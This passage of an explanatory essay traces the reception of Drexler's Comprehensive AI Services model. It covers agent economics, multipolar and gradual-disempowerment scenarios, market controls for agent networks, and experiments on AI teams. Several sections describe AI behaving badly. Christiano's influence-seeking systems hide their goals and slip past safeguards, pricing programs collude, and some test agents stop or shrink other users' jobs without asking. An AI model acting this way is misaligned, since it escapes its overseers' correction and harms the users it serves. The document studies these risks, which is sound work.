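Economists returned to these questions once companies began selling AI agents. In their handbook chapter *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) asked why one big firm does not produce everything, and concluded that the usual obstacles seem to come from human nature. People communicate slowly and mostly dislike work, while AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and need not be designed to shirk. A firm that uses agents can also collect data from their work and copy any improvement to all of them. In one model the chapter describes, falling coordination costs and skills that carry over between industries cause a sudden shift from many specialised firms to a few large ones. This supports Dai's view, although Hadfield and Koh present it as a possibility and stress that nobody can yet be sure what AI agents are optimising.

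*The Coasean Singularity?*, another economics chapter, expects AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically by searching, negotiating and buying for people. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies the idea to companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as law and accounting. Customers used to buy the whole product because connecting parts from different suppliers was too much trouble. If an agent can connect the parts cheaply, customers will pay only for whatever remains hard to assemble.

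The invented example shows why cheaper coordination doesn't automatically favour either side. The table gives the extra value that specialised services must create over ten handovers to match one large system:

| Loss at each handover | Large system loses 10% internally | Large system loses nothing internally |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 0.2% | None (services could be 8% worse) | 2% |

Dai's argument moves the comparison from the left column to the right, and the papers on cheaper markets move it from the top row to the bottom. If both are correct, a fairly small benefit from specialisation is enough to settle the comparison. Researchers could try to measure the handover losses in simulations such as *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where consumers' agents deal with businesses' agents from the first search to the completed order.

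The losses will also differ between kinds of work. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI will favour smaller, more modular firms, partly because knowledge goes out of date faster, which makes broad in-house expertise expensive to maintain. But it predicts that some parts will stay together. A company that has built its operations around one supplier's records system can't easily switch, and the supplier could exploit that dependence. Economists have long recognised this risk as a reason to bring an activity inside the firm.

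Another argument for markets is that AI agents work for different people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two personal assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation. One user cares more about the beach and the other about public transport, so one assistant might give way in return for payment and spend the money on something its user wants more. Even if the assistants were copies of the same model, they would have to bargain because their users want different things. The savings Dai describes arise only when all the copies serve the same person or a group that already agrees.

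The paper, mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, predicts that a large economy of such agents will emerge without anyone planning it. Many people and organisations will control the agents, so perhaps no single party will be able to see the state of the whole system, and combining everyone's preferences could be too much for a central coordinator. Markets could instead reward useful contributions. If one agent answers a user's question with help from three others, payment could pass back along the chain to each of them, encouraging agents to specialise in what they do best. This closely resembles the royalties in Miller and Drexler's proposal, but the resemblance alone is not evidence that the later researchers took the idea from them.

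*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), published in December by several of the same researchers, cites Drexler's 2019 model as a precedent for its suggestion that general intelligence might first appear across a network of agents. In one example, a coordinating agent assembles a financial report after one agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third analyses the trends. The researchers argue that the most advanced models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will choose cheaper specialists that are good enough. They add that specialists may still be slightly cheaper if the advanced models fall in price. However, a slight saving would not make up for ten costly handovers, so this argument also depends on agents working together smoothly.

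The same paper acknowledges that the agents may be copies of one model, which would reduce conflict among them, and that one coordinator could deal with all of them without layers of management. These are essentially the advantages Dai described. An economy could therefore contain millions of specialised agents and still depend on a handful of models.

*Economy of Minds* (2026) tested whether a generalist would take over a simulated economy in which agents bid at auction for the right to work on a problem. The researchers introduced an agent with all four tools available for a set of financial research tasks, including web and company-filing search, and let it compete against specialists. It did not monopolise the work, and specialists frequently outbid it. The paper attributes this to the generalist's instructions, which had to cover everything from formatting to checking the accounts, while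 a specialist's could concentrate on one kind of problem. This is some evidence for dividing work up, at least on those tasks, but the advantage came from instructions and search habits that a developer could give to copies of a single model.

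## Is a world of many AI services safe from gradual or collective failure?

Drexler argued that a large collection of AI services need not behave like one agent with one goal. Even if he was right, a collection can do great harm without having any goal, as bank runs and traffic jams show. Drexler also warned that linked services might accidentally start to act like an agent, and he accepted that instrumental goals "naturally arise as tropisms", which are automatic tendencies like a plant's growth towards light. But he maintained that a system with tropisms is not equivalent to an agent with a will. Several later writers described catastrophes in which that distinction would make little difference.

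### Harm without a villain

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano posted *What failure looks like* in March 2019, two months after Drexler's report came out. In the first half of his scenario, AI gets better at whatever people can measure. Developers can train a system to persuade voters by trying many approaches and counting votes, but they can't train one this way to help voters work out whom to support, because nobody can quickly score the result. Police systems rewarded for reducing complaints might eventually hide failures and intimidate people who complain. People would correct the measures until the corrections became too complicated for them and they had to automate those too. Most people would be getting richer, so there might be no moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

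The second half concerns systems that seek influence. Training tries out a vast number of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence has a good reason to score well, so training may keep it. Such systems would at first provide useful services and look harmless. Later, a war or a serious cyberattack might set off a chain of automation failures that people could not recover from.

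Christiano did not mention Drexler or CAIS, but he thought the danger was the same whether the reasoning took place in one computer or across an economy of interacting agents. Like Drexler, he thought avoiding end-to-end training might help, since people would understand the systems better. But once influence-seeking systems existed, he thought a "messy distributed world" would give them more opportunities. In Christiano's view, Drexler's plan to have some services check others would also run into trouble, because a checker would work only while it understood more than the systems it was checking. A checker trained in a similar way might also seek influence itself.

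Someone who accepts Drexler's claim that bounded training doesn't produce long-term goals can reject the second half of this scenario. The first half is harder to reject, because it only requires services to do well on the measures people gave them.

In March 2021, Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, posted *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which describes a catastrophe with no villain. His main story begins with software that helps managers run companies. The software soon does nearly all of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated companies in mining, construction, power and manufacturing then trade mostly with one another, until they form a self-sufficient "production web". They sell people excellent products at very low prices, so regulators struggle to show harm. By the time people realize that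 the companies are not working for human survival, society depends on them too heavily to shut them down. Industry gradually uses up or destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

Critch told several versions of the story. In one, companies automate engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. They all end the same way because competition to produce more keeps pushing companies in the same direction. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant. The leader may change, and someone who wanders off will hurry to catch up, but the group still arrives. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would therefore achieve little, so Critch wanted researchers to work on reducing the competitive pressure as well.

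A commenter asked where exactly a company with well-aligned AI goes wrong in this story, since it could automate everything, trade as efficiently as its rivals and still spend the proceeds on what its shareholders want. This is a good objection for shareholders, provided they can still tell what their company is doing. It is weaker for people who live on wages, and it doesn't rule out damage, such as pollution, that many owners cause together even when each acts sensibly.

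The production web looks a lot like comprehensive AI services after people have stopped supervising them. Each piece of software has a job, and together they can do everything, including improving the software. But Critch did not cite Drexler, even though he listed much earlier thinking and compared his fastest version to "gray goo", a fear from Drexler's old field. LessWrong's index of posts about the model, *AI Services (CAIS)*, includes neither Critch's post nor Christiano's. The similarities therefore don't show that either post was a response to Drexler's report.

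### Turning the box inside out

Jan Kulveit, a researcher who studies how AI systems and societies interact, used the model much more directly. His *Box inversion hypothesis* (2020) grew out of a retreat in late 2018, where researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Applied Rationality tried to find out what their disagreements about AI safety depended on. Drexler and Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, were central to the discussion. Kulveit spent two years trying to make the resulting idea easier to understand, and he apologised when he published it.

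People who worry about a single superintelligence imagine it in a box, and fear that the box will burst. In Drexler's world the powerful AI is already everywhere outside. Humanity is in the box, and the danger is that the pressure outside will crush it. Kulveit proposed that the two pictures are related in roughly the way that a geometrical operation called circle inversion relates the inside of a circle to the outside. For a circle of radius *r*, inversion moves a point at distance *d* from the centre along the same line to a new distance:

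*d*′ = *r*² / *d*

If the radius is 1, a point 0.1 from the centre moves to a distance of 10, and a point at 10 moves to 0.1. Points on the circle stay where they are. All other points move, but some relationships survive. For example, two curves that cross before the inversion still cross afterwards.

The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that many technical problems in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, have counterparts among the problems of CAIS. The second is that the match is close enough for some solutions to carry over. Kulveit gave these examples, and explained them more fully in *Box inversion revisited* (2023):

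| One agent in a box | Humanity surrounded by services |
|---|---|
| The AI thinks in concepts that people don't share | The catalogue of services stops making sense to people |
| The AI manipulates its operator | Services are addictive |
| A hostile sub-agent forms inside the AI | A hostile pattern forms across many services |
| The AI has to go on accepting correction as it grows more capable | Security services have to go on protecting people as the economy grows more capable |

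The third pair illustrates the method. Training a single AI means searching for something that scores well, and the scoring is never perfect. If some part of the system finds a way to exploit a flaw in the scoring, it scores better, so training strengthens it, which lets it exploit the flaw further. The result is an unintended optimiser of the kind Shah worried about, which researchers used to call a demon.

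Kulveit used the example of research grants. Funding agencies search for good research but judge it imperfectly, by reading applications. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 scientists compete for ten grants and each spends two weeks a year on applications. A few start spending eight weeks and win more often, so the rest have to do the same. There are still only ten grants, but science now loses another 600 weeks of work a year. Nobody wanted this, but a scientist who refuses to take part will soon be replaced by one who doesn't. Kulveit called such a pattern a moloch, after an essay by Scott Alexander about systems that persist although everyone in them hates them.

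Demons and molochs both involve a flawed selection process, something that exploits the flaw, and feedback that makes the exploitation grow. Better tools for examining neural networks might find a demon, because it is inside the AI, but a moloch is spread across thousands of services, so inspecting them one at a time might reveal nothing wrong. This is a serious gap in Drexler's safety case, which relies heavily on testing services separately and controlling what passes between them.

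Services that protect humanity have to be strong enough that nothing can overpower them. Kulveit saw three ways this could go wrong: something might overpower them anyway, they might become a dictatorship (as Charlie Steiner had also feared), or they might change into something people could no longer understand. He compared the problem to building an AI that accepts correction and makes sure its successors do too.

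The service catalogue causes trouble sooner. In Kulveit's reading of CAIS, the catalogue connects what people want to the computation that provides it, and part of the model's safety depends on refusing dangerous requests. Refusing them becomes difficult once machines sell most services to other machines and those services have no obvious purpose in human terms. Kulveit thought European regulators had already faced a version of this problem. They spent years writing rules around dangerous *uses* of AI, and then language models acquired worrying abilities from predicting the next word, a task that looked harmless.

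Kulveit admitted that he could not state the hypothesis mathematically in a satisfactory way, and neither post gives an example of a solution that carries over, so the second part is still a hope. The first part is more persuasive, and it makes Drexler's model less comforting, since replacing one agent with many services may move a problem without removing it. By October 2023, Kulveit guessed that most of the existential risk nobody was addressing came from the versions outside the box. He was fairly optimistic that a company could get a roughly human-level AI to do almost what the company wanted.

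### Institutions that no longer need people

*Box inversion revisited* briefly argues that the economy has to respond to what workers want because they receive about 60% of national income in developed countries. Kulveit asks what would happen if that share fell a hundredfold, to 0.6%. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) built a long paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, on this question. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well mainly because they can't function without them. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders.

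States funded by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and automated its police would depend on its citizens even less. Problems in one institution could also worsen those in another. If governments supported people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues write that the drift can happen while every system follows its instructions, so their argument applies to well-behaved services as much as to agents. It also challenges Drexler's expectation that leaders would keep strategic decisions for themselves. In the paper's scenario, politicians still make the decisions, but AI advises them on what laws to pass, drafts the laws and carries them out.

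The paper proposes measuring how much of the economy AI controls, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. It concedes that limits on AI would probably be stopgaps, because countries that adopted them would lose ground to those that didn't. It also says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one. It says both assume that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power.

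The paper cites Christiano, Critch and an essay by Alexander on an economy that runs without people, but it doesn't cite Drexler. Kulveit knew the services model well, and had made the argument about wages in a post that discussed the model at length. That is good evidence that CAIS was part of the background to his thinking, but it doesn't show that the argument came from Drexler, who had said little about wages and taxes.

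### Regulating the market

*Distributional AGI Safety*, the December 2025 paper that cites Drexler as a precedent, starts from the possibility of collective failure. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that together can do everything a person can, although no single agent can. It could appear gradually, or quite suddenly if somebody introduced a better program for dividing up work. No laboratory would have built it, so there might be nobody responsible for testing it. The researchers suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for tightly connected clusters in the records of which agents deal with each other.

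Drexler wanted developers to make the parts safe by giving each a limited job and limited information. Tomašev and colleagues also want safe parts, but they expect many parties to build the agents, so they focus mostly on the rules of the market where the agents meet. They propose four layers of protection: market design, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation by outside authorities. They would partly seal the market off from the real world. Agents might have to put down a deposit before doing risky work, and lose it if they behaved badly. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop trading when activity rose too sharply. An agent that filled a shared database with near-copies of existing entries would pay a fee for making the database less useful to everyone else.

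One of these measures conflicts with Drexler's advice that AI systems should remember little and know little about one another. Tomašev and colleagues want every agent to have a permanent identity, tied to a legal owner, and a reputation based on its record. This makes it possible to hold somebody responsible, but it also lets agents recognise one another and return favours. The researchers acknowledge the danger of collusion, citing pricing programs that learned to keep prices high without exchanging any messages. They propose searching trading records for signs of collusion, whereas Drexler hoped to prevent the conditions in which it develops.

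They also identify a weakness in their plan. The market is valuable only if its agents can affect the real world, but harm could spread outside the market through any connection that lets them do so. People could approve important actions, but a very capable network might produce more requests than anyone could read. They still think that many agents trading in the open may be easier to govern than one opaque mind, a view close to Drexler's.

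### Teams that miss what one agent would catch

Researchers have begun to measure whether groups of AI agents behave worse than their members. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming jobs to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran most combinations of model and set-up about 30 times.

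One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, sending one home cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The test group of 100 patients included 28 with sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people. Even a perfect one would then spend:

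(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents could not meet both targets and had to decide which mattered more. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The order changed on the second job, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17, so the results don't show that better models generally make worse teams.

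The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that somebody else will deal with a problem. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but only 4 points higher once they adjusted for those three behaviours. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

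Reviewers did not reliably help, even when told to look for safety problems across the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements for the whole project and make one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work. Srinivasan and colleagues chose two jobs on which earlier research had found a gap, so their results don't show how common such gaps are. On a third job, writing consulting proposals, the gap was clear for Opus 4.1 but smaller for most of the newer models.

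All nine agents in those teams had the same employer. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people who have to share something. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers needed their corrections merged before a deadline, and in a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was fully booked. The study compared one coordinator acting for everybody with a team in which each person had an agent and the agents could exchange messages. The table gives results for two models as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

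| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merging corrections | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

In a fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Across the four settings, the study covered 77 scenarios and up to five models from three companies.

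Agents in larger teams often did nothing. When Sonnet 5's agents shared the computing budget, 66% of them took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good total could hide bad treatment of individual users. At the clinic, teams often failed patients even when an agent had the relevant facts. When those facts arrived over several calls, some agent on Opus 5's team had all of them by the end of the run for 80% of the patients the team failed.

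These results support Wei Dai's view that one system acting for everyone avoids a lot of waste. But Paliskara and colleagues found that much of the waste was avoidable. Three extra instructions, including one not to put off urgent patients, raised the Opus 5 team's score at the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. With the computing budget, a team leader told to put the most valuable work first brought groups of four and eight above the coordinator, and every user still had a separate agent. This arrangement fits Drexler's model in that the work stayed divided, but it relies on something very like the overseer that Ngo considered the most dangerous part of the model.

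### How far this applies to bounded services

The agents in both studies were general-purpose models that could use tools, send messages and choose what to do next. Drexler's translator can do none of that, so it could not ignore a colleague's mistake or cancel someone else's job. But the coders in the sepsis study resembled services in one way. Each had a defined piece of work and mostly kept to it, as Drexler wanted services to do, and because of this nobody checked the whole. He would reply that testing the assembled product is also a job, and that people should make sure somebody does it. The experiment supports him, but it also suggests that adding critics isn't enough if they have no authority to change what they find.

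The problem in both studies was also easier than the one Christiano and Kulveit describe. The researchers knew what a good result was and could score every run, so they could tell which remedies worked. Nobody has a similar way to measure whether an economy still serves the people in it.

Simpler experiments come closer to Drexler's services, because each agent makes one choice and then stops. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When given an added sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, nearly all the agents avoided the same road. The average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. The agents failed together because they were alike and had read the same sentence. None had a long-term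 goal or conspired with another. When 15 agents shared the roads with 5 people, the people took the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80.

Drexler recommended variety among AI systems to stop them from conspiring, and it may also help prevent this kind of accident. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to divide themselves between two options. With the Sol model, average completions rose from 6.00 to 7.25 when each agent was given a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine were given the same one. A Gemini model also did best with different numbers. Haiku, a smaller Claude model, always chose the same option, whatever numbers its agents received.

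## How widely was the model accepted within the field?

Nobody seems to have asked alignment researchers directly whether they accepted Drexler's model, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from people who tried to describe the whole field through a map of its disagreements, two literature reviews, a few polls on related questions and a vote on LessWrong. Most of these people thought CAIS was worth arguing about, but hardly any adopted it as their own forecast.

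### A map of the disagreements

In August 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah posted *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, a diagram of the questions on which arguments about AI risk depend. Each box holds a hypothesis, and arrows lead from it to the dangers and research approaches that a particular answer makes more plausible. The arrows stand for evidence, not logical proof. Five of the boxes list Drexler's report as related reading:

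| Box | Question | Drexler's answer in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentive AGI | Is the first AGI best modelled as a single, unbounded, goal-directed agent? | No |
| Incentive for agentive AGI | Do such agents have a worthwhile advantage over other superintelligent systems? | No |
| Modularity over integration | With equal resources, is a collection of modular systems more competent than one integrated system? | Yes, for broad sets of tasks |
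| Current AI research extrapolates to AI services | Will AI still lack broad, persistent, long-term goals as its research is automated? | Yes |
| Recursive self-improvement | Is one system that improves itself more likely than automated research spread across many? | No |

The first two questions go back to the 2012 debate about tools. The fourth is Drexler's central prediction in the form of a question.

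The answer to one question affects the others but doesn't determine them. If an integrated system is more competent than modular ones, people have a stronger incentive to build agents. But somebody could think modules are better and still expect agents, because people might want humanlike machines for their own sake. Another box covers the possibility that agents develop by accident from something else that people or AI systems build. Cottier and Shah also noted that some researchers considered a CAIS-like future probable and still expected an incentive for agents. Those researchers accepted about half of Drexler's argument, so they can't be counted simply as supporters or opponents.

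Cottier and Shah called the first question a "strong crux", meaning that a researcher who changed their answer to it would probably change many of their other views. If the first AGI is a goal-directed agent, it may hide its intentions and find a way around each safeguard, so that nobody recognises the failure in time. Researchers would then want something close to a mathematical proof of safety before switching it on. If it is not such an agent, they can more plausibly watch for problems and correct them as they go. The question therefore affects what safety researchers should work on. The diagram also allowed for the view of some people who preferred to postpone an answer until the field understood agency better.

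Shah had made a similar point earlier that year in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 1)*. He said that if "we believed" AI would develop as Drexler described, "we would probably change what we work on" in technical safety. His "if" suggests that the people he was speaking for did not yet believe it. When he listed who was working on what at the start of the interview, he mentioned CAIS only as Drexler's own project. He described others as trying to get AI systems to learn what people want, limit their side effects, or work out a basic theory of intelligence.

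The map is good evidence that the model was still being debated in 2019, but it can't show how many people were on each side. Cottier and Shah wrote that they had focused on topics they found interesting, and CAIS was one of them. They also left out premises that the field hardly disputed, such as the orthogonality thesis, so their inclusion of Drexler's hypotheses means that those were still controversial. Drexler, Ngo and Wei Dai all commented on drafts, which makes it more likely that both sides would have considered the questions fair.

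Cottier and Shah did estimate one shift in opinion. They thought a large share of the community still expected a sudden jump in AI abilities, but that this share had fallen significantly in the previous few years. They couldn't tell whether people had changed their minds or new people had joined. They named the writings of Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, as a key influence. They did not mention Drexler's writings, which isn't surprising because the speed of takeoff was not his main dispute.

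### Two reviews of the year's research

Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) linked to more than 300 articles, chosen from roughly 500. He put CAIS near the beginning, among the basic arguments about AI risk, as a challenge to the idea of a single agent pursuing a goal. He used his own specialisation in AI research, rather than plumbing, to explain why specialisation might continue. He also reported the objection about integrated systems and two replies to it. One was that services can also be integrated through coordination, and the other was Hanson's comparison with giant firms.

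He also clarified that Drexler allows for a system that can learn in many domains, and claims only that each system will specialise for efficiency and become competent in a few. He added that lower traditional risks did not mean safety, since risks from the whole collection of systems might be greater.

Shah's account is generous, but it isn't an endorsement. He explained that he tried to describe each work in terms its author would accept and put his own opinions in italics. He still held his objection about performance.

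Shah thought people in AI safety generally agreed that superhuman agents would not necessarily treat people well, that people should have a good technical reason to expect that they would, and that nobody had such a reason yet. Someone who accepted Drexler's model could agree with all three statements, so this agreement does not show whether the field accepted the model. It does show that the field's shared argument was still about agents a year after the report.

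The other review came from Larks, a forum writer who compares AI safety organisations each year to help donors decide where to give. In December 2019, Larks listed Drexler's report first among the Future of Humanity Institute's research and filed it under forecasting. Larks thought the report matched events to some extent, because the world did have many specialised AI systems, but added that some teams were working directly on AGI and that in machine learning, a system that does everything often ends up beating one with a structure that people designed. Larks found the report very dense, struggled to summarise it and recommended reading it. Larks called two of the institute's other papers excellent but did not say this of Drexler's. Larks was judging whether organisations produced good work for their budgets, so even warm praise would have been weak evidence about whether services were the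 likely future.

These documents are less independent than they look. Shah wrote the best-known summary of the report, drew the map with Cottier, gave the podcast overview and wrote one of the two reviews. Pablo's reading list on the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki includes two more items by Shah, and Larks's review links to the map. Mentions of CAIS were nearly everywhere in 2019 and early 2020, but much of that visibility came from Shah, who thought the report deserved a careful explanation and disagreed with one of its main forecasts.

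Ngo had not yet read Shah's summary when he wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, but he had talked to Drexler several times and read most of the report. He considered the ideas important and "well worth engaging with", but was sceptical about many of the conclusions. Shah's judgement was much the same, and because the two studied the model separately, their agreement is stronger evidence than several documents by Shah alone.

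### Polls that asked about something else

In November 2020, LessWrong published *AGI Predictions*, a set of questions that readers could answer by clicking on a scale from 0% to 100%. Any user of the site could take part. The question closest to Drexler's concerns was "Will a single AGI or AGI project achieve a decisive strategic advantage?" The poll used Bostrom's definition of such an advantage, which is enough of a lead in technology and other things to dominate the world completely. An undated table of results, *elicit questions*, gives these figures:

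| Question | Combined forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will a single AGI or AGI project achieve a decisive strategic advantage? | 62% | 86 |
| Will AGI cause an existential catastrophe? | 37% | 102 |
| Will it do so without further work by the existing alignment community? | 53% | 95 |
| Will there be an arms race in the lead-up to AGI? | 76% | 91 |

The first result fits badly with Drexler's hope that people would use services to build defences strong enough to contain any later agent. But it doesn't show that the forecasters rejected his model, because they could have expected services to come first and the defences to fail or never be built. Someone who answered 5% might have been convinced by Drexler or have expected several equally powerful AGI agents to restrain one another.

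The poll's wording makes the results even harder to interpret. The poll adapted its definition of AGI from Cottier and Shah, who had defined it as a system, "not necessarily agentive", that at least matches any human at nearly every economically relevant mental task. The poll's version required a *unified* system. A reader who fully agreed with Drexler might therefore have answered that AGI in this sense would never matter much, and someone who thought advanced AI was impossible could have given the same low numbers. One commenter noticed part of the problem and asked whether the questions left out catastrophes caused by narrow AI, by many AIs together, or by an AI-run economy that made pollution worse. Another pointed out that people could see earlier votes, with names attached, before voting.

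Clarke and colleagues (2021) ran a more careful survey, limited to researchers in AI safety and governance. In August 2020 they wrote to 135 of them, at organisations including the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. One scenario was the single hostile system in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and another was the influence-seeking systems in the second half of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

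*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* found that researchers as a group rated the scenarios about equally likely, although individuals held definite and differing opinions. By 2020, then, the scenario Drexler had criticized, a single superintelligent agent, did not dominate. This gives some support to his complaint that people had paid too much attention to it. But the survey covered how things might go wrong, not what form AI would take, and it did not ask about CAIS. A researcher who had moved away from the single-agent scenario might have moved to Christiano's, in which AI systems do acquire goals of their own.

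Other surveys from this period are even less informative. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) reports answers from 44 out of about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Its two questions were about the size of the risk from too little technical safety research and the size of the risk from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Either risk could be high or low if AI took the form of services, so the answers don't show whether respondents accepted the model.

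The Modelling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project, whose introduction appeared on 16 August 2021, links back to Cottier and Shah's map. The project tried to model how hypotheses about AI depend on one another, so the link shows that the map remained useful, not that more people had come to believe Drexler's answers. As late as February 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reported a lack of data on which safety arguments and scenarios AI experts found most plausible. Many of the experts in that survey had little exposure to even the core concepts of AI safety, so it is doubtful that many people outside the alignment field had a view on CAIS.

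### The verdict on LessWrong

Each year, LessWrong users review posts that are at least a year old. In the *2019 Review*, which finished in early 2021, 88 people voted on 116 posts. The 61 voters with the highest standing on the site ranked Christiano's *What failure looks like* first and *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which introduced the term mesa-optimisation, second. Shah's summary of Drexler's report was not in the top fifteen. The site's editors still included it in the modularity volume of a four-book set of just over 50 essays from 2019.

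The ranking measures how valuable people found a post, which can differ from whether they agreed with it. The ranked post was also Shah's rather than Drexler's. Some users said in the *2019 review voting results* discussion that they had avoided voting on alignment posts because they didn't feel able to judge them. Another user replied that AI posts had received about as many votes as other posts, so the abstentions probably made little difference to the order.

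The written reviews are more informative than the ranking. Shah's summary received two, one of them from Shah himself, who stood by both of his original objections. The other came from the reader who thought Drexler had moved the discussion forward by spelling out common intuitions, even though they were a poor guide to AGI. This reviewer didn't believe the report's case but claimed to have passed a basic "ideological Turing test" for CAIS in several conversations, which means explaining the position well enough that its supporters would take the speaker for one of them.

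That may be a better reception than Drexler's writing usually gets. According to *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, people keep "not quite knowing what to do with" his writing or how to combine it with their other ideas, and those who dismiss it have often replaced his argument with a simpler one. The essay treats his writing as a guide to what people could build, not as a straight prediction or quite as a recommendation. That description fits his recent essays better than the 2019 report, which made a forecast and gave advice. But readers of the report had a similar difficulty, since it is hard to accept or reject a forecast without knowing which events would count against it. In March 2019, a LessWrong user asked for the model's boldest near- and medium-term predictions, and the question drew 17 comments.

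Scores and comment counts at least show when people were paying attention. By April 2025, Shah's summary had 122 points on LessWrong, compared with 71 for Ngo's criticisms and 35 for McCluskey's review. The site's index of posts about AI services then listed 23 items. Seven were from 2019, three from 2020 and none from 2021. Three more appeared in late 2022 and eight in 2023, when people had large language models to compare the model with.

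## How well did the report hold up once large language models arrived?

In March 2019, a LessWrong user asked for the boldest predictions about the next ten years that followed from the Comprehensive AI Services model. They had to be fairly likely if Drexler was right and much less likely on a rival view, such as Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's. A prediction of faster progress than most academics expected would not count, because all sides expected that. OpenAI had published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out. GPT-2 was a large language model, a network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Within about four years, models of this kind could translate, write code and answer medical questions, and readers began to check the report against them.

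### The predictions of 2019

The question drew four answers, none very bold. One respondent guessed that Drexler would see a 15% chance of AI research moving away from deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) and reinforcement learning within a decade, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute might say 25%, since it saw more need for fundamental insights. If no such move happens by 2029, the result will favour Drexler by a ratio of only 0.85 to 0.75. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would then consider Drexler's 53% likely.

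Ngo believed that services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single superhuman AGI existed. To make this more exact, he proposed listing jobs such as lawyer, doctor, scientist and chief executive. A job would count as automatable once a publicly available service let an equally skilled person do it just as well in under a quarter of the time a specialist used to need, or let an untrained person do it in about the specialist's time. Ngo claimed that over 75% of the listed jobs would meet this test within the first 75% of the time until that AGI arrived. The deadline would be 2034 if the AGI arrived in 2039, and 2025 if it arrived in 2027.

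The user who asked the question objected that a gap of a few months would be much less striking than the percentages suggested. Ngo answered that a figure in years would mostly reflect how soon someone expected AGI. That is a fair point, but nobody can check a forecast stated in his percentages until AGI exists.

Another answer was that if general-purpose research stopped producing impressive progress and specialised uses became more profitable, money would move to laboratories that concentrated on applications. General-purpose research kept advancing, so this prediction went untested. A commenter listed services to expect, including text generators, personal assistants, better search and translation, and medical advice. Most of these arrived, although few of Bostrom's readers would have predicted otherwise.

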